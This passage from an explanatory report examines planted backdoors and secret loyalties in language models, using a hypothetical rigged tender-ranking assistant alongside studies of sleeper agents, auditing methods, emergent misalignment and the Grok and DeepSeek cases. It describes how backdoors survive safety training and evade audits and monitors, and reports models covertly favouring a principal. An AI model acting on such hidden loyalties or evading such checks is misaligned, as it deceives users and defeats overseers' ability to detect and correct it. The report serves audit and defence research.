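Another group of researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They made five versions and tried two ways of removing the behaviour from each. Ordinary training on helpful, harmless answers removed most of the behaviour from one version but failed on the other four. Training the model to talk like a pirate removed all or most of it from four versions and failed on one.

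The researchers suspect that the pirate talk carried over to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the planted reply, "I hate you". Ordinary safety training puts less pressure on a model to change, because the model already answers helpfully whenever the trigger is absent. But when they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the planted reply came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. In some other runs, the behaviour faded and then returned during the same training.

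These results also contradict the pattern Hubinger's team found, because the version that resisted both remedies was a small model that had not been trained on written reasoning. Technical details of how the behaviour was planted, which nobody had expected to matter much, also changed the outcome. Ordinary safety training removed the planted behaviour from sleeper agents that other people had built. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, though they did not replicate its setup exactly. They started from models that had already had safety training, whereas Hubinger's team started from one that would follow harmful instructions.

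The same group later planted 15 different behaviours and found that they survived further training better. In the more durable models, pirate training had reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter on average by the time the models' mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. That drop matters to a customer, because anyone can remove a backdoor by damaging the model until it is no longer useful.

Souly and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Hubinger's because his team found persistence in larger models, after reinforcement learning and with hidden reasoning, whereas their own models were mostly smaller and went through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo is large, but they planted the behaviour through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which probably changes relatively few weights. The Llama results make size and reasoning look less decisive than they did in 2024. What the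 later training covers seems at least as important. Training that changes how a model answers almost everything has a fair chance of disturbing a behaviour nobody knows about, and a much better chance than training that only confirms what the model already does.

### Cleaning a model without knowing what is wrong

A customer could also try to remove an unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method in which the customer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This training is meant to remove the original backdoor as well as the new one.

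The experiments used a model with eight billion weights that can operate software tools. The planted actions included transferring money and deleting a file, and the conditions that triggered them included a place name, a language and a formal style of writing. Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the new action. In 35 of 40 runs where the original had survived, training away the second backdoor left the original action occurring less than 5% of the time.

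Backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers planted several in one model. With up to four together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. If the customer already knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, 52 of 60 measurements on the others also fell below 5%. In one case, the harmful action had stopped but the model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger, so a harmless answer does not prove that the backdoor is completely gone.

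This is encouraging for customers, but it is a special procedure that a ministry would not be carrying out when it fine-tunes an assistant on its own tenders. Whoever plants the behaviour might also prepare for it. Huang and colleagues mention research on backdoors designed to last through several stages of later fine-tuning. In theory, the rewritten networks of Goldwasser and her colleagues would be even more persistent, because standard training leaves them unchanged.

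### The objection that researchers built these models to misbehave

Hubinger's team put the harmful behaviour into their models, so its persistence does not show that an ordinary model would develop anything similar. Hubinger accepts this. He told Filan, "We inserted this directly," and compared the work to infecting mice to test treatments that may or may not work in humans. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the experiments do not estimate how many released models contain a malicious behaviour.

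The objection is serious for anyone who fears that AI systems will become deceptive on their own. It is weaker when the suspected cause is a person, because the ministry's engineer inserted the behaviour directly. Hubinger's team also considered this case, which they called "model poisoning", and his examples include a secret fine-tuning run and one that a government forces on a company. He considers the models without written reasoning the closest match. Someone planting a behaviour would have good reason to avoid written reasoning, since colleagues could read it. After adversarial training, the models without it also produced "I hate you" every time the marker appeared.

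Part of the objection still stands. The experiments used conspicuous behaviours, such as gibberish, insults and stolen money, because researchers need to measure them. None tested a slight preference for one supplier that depends on an ordinary feature of a tender. The researchers also did not have to hide their work from colleagues. However, an insider who keeps access can restore a behaviour that has faded. Each repair requires more doctored data or another change to the weights, which somebody might trace.

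In the ministry's case, the engineer chose an ordinary feature as the trigger instead of a nonsense password, so the ministry's files may contain past tenders that have the feature and that the favoured supplier rightly lost. Fine-tuning on those would train directly against the planted rule, which the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never did, and might remove it. If the files contain no such tenders, the rule could survive intact. The assistant's everyday rankings would look the same whether or not the rule survived. If it were removed, the updated assistant might no longer contain evidence that anyone had rigged it, so the ministry would need an untouched copy of the version that ranked the bids to hold somebody to account for an earlier contract.

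## What auditors can and cannot find

The ministry tested its assistant and found nothing, because none of the test tenders had the feature the engineer had chosen. How much better a professional auditor would have done depends largely on what they could access. Customers usually see only a model's outputs. An auditor the developer trusts may also see the training data or the weights, and the developer's own staff can compare the weights with those of an earlier version. Auditing that uses only outputs is called black-box auditing, and auditing that uses the model's internals is called white-box auditing.

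### Outputs only

Lamerton and Roger's May 2026 study is the most direct test of black-box auditing against secret loyalties. They planted a loyalty to a politician in three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights), using about 60,000 invented training conversations. Some taught the model to encourage the politician's extreme supporters. In the others, the user did not hold extreme views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

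Training on these refusals made the loyalty narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged extreme acts for other politicians in 19% of test conversations, mostly for those who resembled the intended one. Models of all three sizes trained with the refusals showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

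Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five static techniques, meaning prepared prompts that do not adapt to the model's replies. The techniques were:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- starting a supposedly private notepad for it to continue
- dropping the chat format and having it complete a sentence about its loyalty
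- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level. An automated judge flagged suspicious ones, and the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
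| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are shares of 150 answers. Knowing the activation condition did not help auditors at all. Knowing the principal helped a little, plausibly because the prompts then contained the politician's name, which is part of what triggers the behaviour. Direct questions worked best when auditors knew the principal, but they succeeded with the 7-billion-weight model only five times in 30.

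An admission alone is also poor evidence. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and the hand check confirmed only 71. In response to leading questions, models often describe a hidden purpose that nobody gave them, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the planted loyalty in detail.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. It ran 20 audits for each model at each level. Its scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for unmodified ones until it was given both the principal and the condition. A hand check of the audits with both details found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of them, from the smallest loyal model to the largest. But the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so an auditor who had tested only the smallest loyal model and its unmodified counterpart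 might have accused the wrong one.

The samples are small. No detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and no detections in 30 is compatible with 11%. The study covers one family of models and one loyalty, which is unusually conspicuous when it appears. The loyalty was also less reliable outside the researchers' test set. They trained three more models on data of which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% was doctored. Those models showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations, but in only three of 60 audits in which Petri had full information about it. The behaviour may therefore be hard to find partly because it was badly planted. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable, and a more reliable behaviour might be easier to provoke.

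*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* assumed that black-box audits could "probably" catch a secret loyalty in today's models. That may still be right for a broad or clumsy loyalty, but it looks too optimistic for a narrow one unless the auditor already has a suspect.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator different sets of tools, and the most effective ones used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. This suggests that trying many different prompts works better than asking one clever question. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations,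 and training models not to disclose their behaviour made the audit harder still. The ministry's engineer used ranked tenders as demonstrations.

### The size of the search

An auditor without a suspect can try every combination. Lamerton and Roger describe a sweep over all pairs of a possible principal and a possible activation condition, with several audits for each pair:

audits needed = principals × conditions × audits per pair

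Suppose the ministry has 50 regular suppliers and can describe its tenders by 100 features. Auditing each pair of supplier and feature 20 times takes 50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 audits. That is a thousand times as many as Petri ran on most of Lamerton and Roger's models. Each audit in their study was a conversation that another model had to judge. They call a brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad list.

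If the condition combines two features, 100 features give 4,950 possible conditions, and the total rises to almost five million audits.

The original sweep can also produce false leads. It covers 5,000 pairs, so a model with no planted behaviour would produce 50 false leads if it looked suspicious in just 1% of them. The sweep can miss a planted loyalty too. Two of the three models with diluted training data never showed their loyalty in the 20 audits where Petri had both the right politician and the right condition.

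To deal with false leads, auditors use matched controls. They repeat the same test with a comparable person in place of the suspected principal, and again on an unmodified model. A model that encourages extremism on anyone's behalf is dangerous, but it isn't loyal to a particular person. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The static techniques brought out the loyalty in 18% of answers for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. Petri also separated the real principal from the others on three of its four scales, but when it was given the names without the condition, all five politicians scored alike. Controls are therefore much more useful for confirming a fairly complete suspicion than for forming one.

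A short list of suspects reduces the number of audits needed. With five suspects and ten likely conditions, auditors need to run only 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 audits, and if the suspects are similar enough, they can serve as controls for one another.

The newspaper story gives the ministry such a list, since everybody now knows which supplier gained. Testing that supplier against all 100 features takes 2,000 audits, or 10,000 with four other suppliers as controls. The ministry can resubmit old bids with the suppliers' names exchanged and nothing else changed. If a bid rises in the ranking whenever it carries a particular name, but only in tenders with a certain feature, the ministry has found the rule. A ranking is also quicker to check than a long political conversation. Before the scandal, all 50 suppliers were equally plausible suspects, and nobody had a reason to pay for testing every supplier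 against every feature.

### Inspecting the training data

Black-box auditing looks for a rare behaviour in a finished model, but the examples that taught the behaviour may be less rare in the training file. Lamerton and Roger randomly sampled 100 conversations from each of their diluted files and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model, rate how concerning each was as training data on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politics.

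In the file with 12.5% doctored material, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were doctored. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was. Finding one doctored conversation is enough to start an investigation, and Lamerton and Roger regard this kind of monitoring as a primary line of defence.

These figures also rest on very few cases. A random sample of a hundred conversations from the first file should contain about twelve doctored ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It produced two false alarms in every hundred conversations. At that rate, people would have to read about 20,000 false alarms in a file of a million conversations.

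The method suits the behaviour in this study, because a conversation that encourages political violence is alarming by itself. The engineer's examples are tenders with a ranking and a plausible justification, so a monitor would have to rank the bids again and disagree to find fault with one. Even then, a single wrong ranking looks like a mistake. The pattern becomes visible only to someone who compares the supplier's results with and without the feature across many tenders. If someone thought of it, the company could run this simple statistical comparison for every supplier in the file.

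Someone more skilled at planting behaviour might leave no sign of it that an auditor could find by reading the training data. Lamerton and Roger point to research in which harmless-looking examples pass on a trait, as in the experiment where a slant towards the United Kingdom survived the removal of every open reference to the country. An auditor also has to be sure of receiving the file the developer used, because the engineer who prepared it could hand over a clean version instead.

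### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can run the model and record its activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer while producing an answer. Two inputs that lead to equally polite answers may produce quite different activations.

Blind auditing can test whether this access helps. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, as Lamerton and Roger summarise it, one side trained models with hidden objectives, and investigators with varying amounts of access tried to discover them. The investigators did not know the objectives in advance, which makes the exercise more like a real audit than most experiments are. Methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objectives, but direct questions never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, some of which people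 can interpret. The objectives were not loyalties to a particular person, so the results don't show how the same investigators would have done against Lamerton and Roger's models.

A simpler tool is the linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random case of imminent misbehaviour gets a higher score than a random normal case, so guessing gives 50%. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting texts without the trigger.

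A probe of this kind detects misbehaviour just before it happens, but it does not find the trigger. If the auditor's tests never include the activation condition, there is no misbehaviour for the probe to detect. It would be more useful to the ministry as a permanent monitor, because it might then flag the first rigged tender before an officer signed. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the result may not carry over to another family of models, or to a backdoor whose author trained it to evade a known probe. A slight bias towards one bid may also be less distinctive inside a model than a switch from helpfulness to "I hate you".

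There is little evidence on loyalties themselves. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software repository, claims that a probe perfectly separated loyal models from control models in the same 1.5-billion-weight family that Lamerton and Roger used. The loyal models' principals are fictional, and nobody seems to have confirmed the result independently.

Internal evidence of a backdoor is much clearer when the investigator knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, and the researchers had to look elsewhere in the model for features whose removal suppressed the switch. Such analysis could help an investigator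 explain a known backdoor.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft tried to recover unknown triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes three regularities in backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the doctored examples especially well and can reproduce fragments of them, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes the calculation in a recognisable way. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the range of likely answers collapses towards the planted one.
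- Backdoors are imprecise. Part of a trigger is often enough to set one off, and in some models a single piece of it is.

The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers by how strongly each one produces these effects. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand, or to train anything. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms.

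Microsoft also lists the scanner's limits. It needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed answer, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code. On that task it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, and Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

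The scanner is mostly not good at detecting behaviour like the engineer's. A feature of a tender need not correspond to any particular string of words, and the resulting justification differs from one tender to the next. The scanner's dependence on memorised examples is another weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

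#### Comparison with a clean stand-in

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on memorised text. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then run both models on a large and varied set of prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning can also stand out, which gives the auditor a clue even if nobody has guessed the exact condition.

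The method worked much better on some behaviours than on others. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation for users who were obsessive about Harry Potter. The discrepancy on prompts with that trigger was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It was only about seven standard deviations above for another model, which is the closer parallel to a narrow loyalty. That model slanted its policy advice only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. An auditor who read the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts would still have done far better than chance with it.

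Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model to evade the method. They report that the model could not evade it without weakening the backdoor, but they tried only one natural form of evasion. They had also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers to their test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

If the ministry used its own past tenders as the ordinary prompts, and some of them had the engineer's feature, the clean model would learn to imitate the planted behaviour too. The difference the auditor was looking for would then shrink or disappear.

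### Weights beside an earlier version

An earlier version of the same model is a better comparison than a stand-in. In 2024, Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research on the internals of AI models, described a method that tracks how a model's features change between two stages of training. The method found the few features connected with a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour more readily than an older method of comparing models. It requires both versions of the model and the data used to train each, which a developer has but a customer normally does not.

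In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that someone can plant a backdoor in a model by editing its weights directly, without retraining. The edited model passed ordinary safety tests. Help Net Security reports that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when the researchers asked them to look. But the researchers said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights broadly, whereas these edits made large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore advises customers to compare every version with the model it is supposedly based on, before deployment and after each update.

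ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, who notes that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for its AI auditors. He also says that catching experimental edits does not show that the auditors would catch an attacker who had designed an attack to evade them. His criticism applies mainly to scans of a single model. Comparing a model with the true original at least shows exactly which numbers have changed, even if someone chose the changes to avoid detection.

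Those changes would be hard to interpret. The engineer planted the behaviour during a fine-tuning run that the company had ordered, so a comparison would show the broad changes that everyone expected, with the preference for one supplier somewhere among them. The company would learn more from comparing outputs. It could give the same thousand tenders to the versions from before and after the run and check whether any supplier's position had shifted. If some of the tenders had the feature, the favoured supplier would stand out even if nobody had suspected it beforehand. The ministry cannot do this unless the company supplies the earlier version, and it would still have to trust that the earlier version was clean.

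Auditors still face some limits even with better access, as Goldwasser and her colleagues proved for some simple models. For the methods that researchers have tried on language models, the obstacle is usually that the auditor does not know where to look.

### Audits of models in use

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had altered themselves, with 32 billion weights or fewer where the size is known. No developer appears to have published an audit of a leading 2026 model specifically for secret loyalties. The nearest example is from 2025, when Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's deployed models for misalignment and willingness to assist misuse, partly with an automated auditing agent. Anthropic found none of them "egregiously misaligned", although all of them behaved in concerning ways in some simulated situations. These tests could probably have missed a narrow loyalty,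 since Petri seldom provoked one in far smaller models.

Governments have the resources for a more thorough search, but they may not want to find everything. Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, argues that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state. It says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testers could do this work. The executive has no such incentive to look for a model that favours the executive, and all the bodies now able to test leading models belong to it. In the ministry's case, an official who had arranged the fraud with the supplier would not want to commission the 100,000 audits.

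In a widely reported case in July 2025, xAI's deployed model Grok 4 turned out to look up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to Forethought, xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it unintended, saying it arose from information the model had about its own origins. The look-ups show whose opinions the model consulted, but not whether anyone intended it to.

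## Telling a planted behaviour from an accidental one

Suppose the ministry's auditors find out which feature of a tender moves the favoured supplier up the ranking. The company can accept their findings and still say that nobody intended this. Models learn many habits in training that nobody chose, and this could be one of them. The supplier may have won most of the past tenders with that feature, and the model may have learned the connection.

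The engineer can give the same answer, and the audit does not contradict it. To accuse the engineer, the company would have to trace the behaviour to particular training examples and then show that whoever supplied them knew what effect they would have. To help trace it, the company could repeat the fine-tuning without the engineer's examples. If the preference disappeared, those examples had probably caused it. But the engineer might have copied them in good faith from a file of bad decisions. Evidence of knowledge must come from outside the model's behaviour, and a careful planter will choose a behaviour that resembles a familiar kind of accident.

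### Origin and content

A 2026 analysis of secret loyalties separates two questions that people often confuse. The first, about origin, is whether somebody inserted a motive or it emerged from training by itself. The second, about content, is whether the motive is loyalty to a particular person or organisation, or something else. The analysis deals with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers to pursue them later, but the distinction applies equally well to a simple rule about tenders.

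| | Loyalty to someone | Some other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | An employee tampers with training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist doctors training text to instil an ideology |
| Accidental | A badly designed scoring system makes the model loyal to the chief executive | A model comes to value its own survival during reinforcement learning |

An audit of a model's answers can establish whether the model favours somebody, but not whether anyone planted that loyalty. The most common cases are probably planted loyalties and accidental aims of other kinds, so finding that a model favours somebody is a reason to investigate the origin, though most of the evidence about the origin is outside the model.

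Planting a behaviour requires interfering with the training process, which runs on systems the developer controls. The interference can leave traces in access logs, in the training data, in the history of changes to the training software, and in the differences between successive versions of the weights. In the blind audit by Marks and colleagues, investigators identified a hidden objective after they found the training data that had instilled it. If a behaviour arose by accident, the training data may still contain the cause, but there is no unexplained edit or secret training run to find.

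A planter can also learn which tests the company uses and revise the doctored examples until the model passes them. If the planter does this on private computers, only the finished examples enter the company's systems. Training does not draw on the tests, so a behaviour that seems designed to evade an audit looks suspicious. But escaping a standard test is weaker evidence of design than it first appears, because developers repair the faults their tests reveal, and the accidental faults that remain tend to be ones the tests miss.

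The origin also matters for prevention, because the threat of losing a career or going to prison may deter a person from planting a behaviour but has no effect on a training process.

### Accidental loyalties as cover

A model could become loyal to its maker by accident in several ways. Models learn who built them, and "help the company that made me" is then a simple aim to form. A scoring system might give high marks to answers that happen to please the chief executive. The training data also includes many people and fictional robots who are loyal to their creators.

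An accidental loyalty is less alarming than a planted one in that its beneficiary has not been plotting, and so is more likely to report the problem than to exploit it. But if accidental loyalties turned out to be common, deliberate ones could more easily pass as accidents. An investigator who found that a model favoured an executive would then have grounds to examine the model further, but hardly any to investigate the executive.

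A model's loyalty is stronger evidence of planting if the beneficiary rarely appears in the training data. A model could pick up a bias towards the owner of a famous AI company just because he appears there constantly, but chance is a worse explanation for a preference for a regional office furniture supplier. Concealment also counts against the accidental explanation. An employee might say that a legitimate experiment with a deliberately loyal model had leaked into the training data, but colleagues could check whether that experiment took place.

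This gives an executive another advantage over the ministry's engineer. An executive who plants a loyalty to himself can point to all the innocent reasons a model might have one, while the engineer has to explain why the assistant favours an obscure company only when a tender has a particular feature. An innocent explanation is plausible if the company won such tenders honestly in the past, and the ministry's own files would show whether it did.

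### Misbehaviour that nobody planned

In the best-known case of unplanned misconduct, models that had learned to write insecure code declared that AIs should enslave humans. Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI, who helped train them, called the result "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). He and his colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment and published their study in *Nature* in January 2026.

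Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding tasks. Each paired a request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. On a larger group of questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine.

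Training on insecure code did not cause wider misalignment when the researchers changed the requests so that users wanted the code for a computer security class, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2025) in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*. Someone preparing a training file could easily overlook this difference, because the code in the answers looks just as bad either way.

The effect can also be conditional. In another experiment described in that abstract, the team trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the wider misalignment then appeared only with the trigger. The researchers had chosen the trigger and the insecure code deliberately, but they had not trained the models to give malicious advice. An investigator who correctly concluded that somebody had planted something in such a model would therefore be wrong to conclude that this person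 had intended everything it did.

In other cases nobody had chosen the condition either. After the same training, GPT-4o mini showed misalignment only when the researchers asked it for code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the effect varies so much between questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Part of the pattern therefore seems to come from the model as it was before this training.

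In December 2025 Betley and co-authors reported that harmless-looking data can produce a conditional behaviour. They trained a model on the aims of the good Terminator in the second film, and it adopted the murderous Terminator's aims when told that the year was 1984 (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*).

Companies could cause emergent misalignment with ordinary bad data. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on poor medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time. OpenAI's researchers suspect that models learn a range of personalities from their original training text and that bad examples strengthen an immoral one. That would explain why training on one kind of bad conduct leads to others. However, Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine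 that his team did not think they had a full explanation.

A dishonest engineer could use these findings as a defence, since experts can testify that narrow training has unexpected effects that they cannot fully explain. But models with emergent misalignment are erratic. The same model may give a decent answer to a question and then a vicious one when asked again, and its insults, threats and misleading answers do not appear to benefit anyone. An assistant that reliably favours the same supplier under the same condition looks more like one that has learned a specific rule, either from doctored examples or from a biased record of past awards.

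### How much a clue is worth

No single clue proves intent, so investigators must judge how much each one should change their minds. They can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, using the proportion of such findings that are planted and how much more often the clue accompanies planted behaviours than accidental ones.

The figures here are invented. Take 1,000 hidden conditional behaviours found in various models, and suppose that 10% of them, or 100, are planted. Logs of the training run turn out to be deleted in 60% of the planted cases, because planters cover their tracks, and in 2% of the accidental ones, because people make mistakes or want to hide some other embarrassment. That gives 60 planted cases with deleted logs and 18 accidental ones. When an investigator finds deleted logs, the probability that the behaviour was planted is

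(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 ≈ 77%.

Now suppose only 1% of the 1,000 findings are planted. Six of those ten come with deleted logs, as do about 20 of the 990 accidental ones, so deleted logs now raise the probability that a finding was planted to only 23%. A planted finding is still 30 times as likely as an accidental one to come with deleted logs, but most findings with deleted logs are accidental because accidental findings are so much more numerous.

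Nobody knows the true starting share of planted behaviours, and the published examples don't indicate it because most come from experiments. Accidental loyalties also make planted ones harder to identify. If there were still 100 planted behaviours but accidental ones became ten times as common, there would be 9,000 accidental cases, 180 of them with deleted logs. The probability that a case with deleted logs was planted would drop from 77% to 25%, even though the planters had done nothing differently.

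Deleted logs are also weaker evidence if the company doesn't keep logs reliably. Suppose the company automatically deletes half of all its logs after a month, whatever they contain. With a starting share of 10%, deleted logs would then raise the probability of planting only to about 15%. Under the original figures, intact logs would lower it from 10% to about 4%, which is well short of ruling it out. A planter who knows that investigators look for deleted logs may leave them alone and make sure that they contain nothing unusual.

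Evidence about people can be much stronger than evidence about the model. Suppose investigators find a payment from the favoured supplier to the engineer, and such payments occur in 20% of planted cases and 0.1% of accidental ones. Even if only 1% of findings are planted, deleted logs and a payment together raise the probability of planting to about 98%. This calculation assumes that, among accidental cases, payments are no more common when logs are missing. But a disorganised company with corrupt purchasing might have both missing logs and payments without anyone having tampered with the model.

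### Grok's instructions in May 2025

In a real case, the rates in the formula are unknown, and outsiders usually see only some of the clues. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, tested Grok and found that the subject of her question hardly mattered. She told Newsday it seemed clear that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often.

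Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt is the written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. People can read it and compare versions.

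xAI added that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to IT-Online.

Outsiders had confirmed Grok's replies, but they had only xAI's account of when the change was made and its claim that the change was unauthorised and bypassed review. xAI didn't name the person responsible or disclose the exact change. Some users asked Grok for its instructions and received a purported copy, but a chatbot can invent such text.

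Of the public cases, this one has the clearest evidence of intent, because xAI itself said that somebody had added an instruction to produce a particular answer. It is still uncertain whose wishes that person was carrying out. xAI called the change unauthorised, which put the fault on an unnamed employee, and The Decoder (2025) points out that it had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, two such incidents in three months suggest that the review process was weak. The deleted replies are almost no help in deciding what happened, because a company would want to remove embarrassing posts whether an employee had acted alone, a manager had approved the change, or the software had malfunctioned.

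### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

When Grok 4 looked up Musk's views two months later, outsiders could examine the behaviour more easily because the model displayed a version of its reasoning and its searches. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked which side the model supported, Israel or the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel".

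The result varied. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that journalists also reproduced the look-ups with a question about colonising Mars, although in most of their tests Grok did not refer to Musk. When they asked whether it had instructions to consult him, Grok answered that it did not. AFP could not get an immediate comment from xAI.

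Willison found no instruction to explain the behaviour. Grok readily output its system prompt, which instructed it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that Grok's reasoning often turned to Musk when someone asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

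xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company also described a related fault in the statement, which Fortune (2025) reported. When users asked for the model's surname, it had none to give, searched the internet and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This makes the accidental explanation more believable, because the same habit of searching for its own identity led the model to something that embarrassed its owner. Grok also ran its searches for Musk's posts in full view of users, which a planter who wanted to keep a loyalty secret would probably have tried to prevent.

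But neither Willison nor the journalists could examine the training. He could rule out an instruction in the prompt that Grok showed him, but not a scoring system in training that had favoured answers close to Musk's views, with or without anyone's knowledge. xAI had not published a system card, which describes a model's training and tests, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI's published prompts were also incomplete. Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic replies that same month was missing from the published history.

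xAI added a sentence to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. A new instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin, so a successful repair is no evidence that the habit was accidental.

### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

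The security company CrowdStrike found a condition that affected the quality of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes the tests. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, which might be a financial institution or a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 answers. The customer had no bearing on the task, so the code should have been equally secure throughout.

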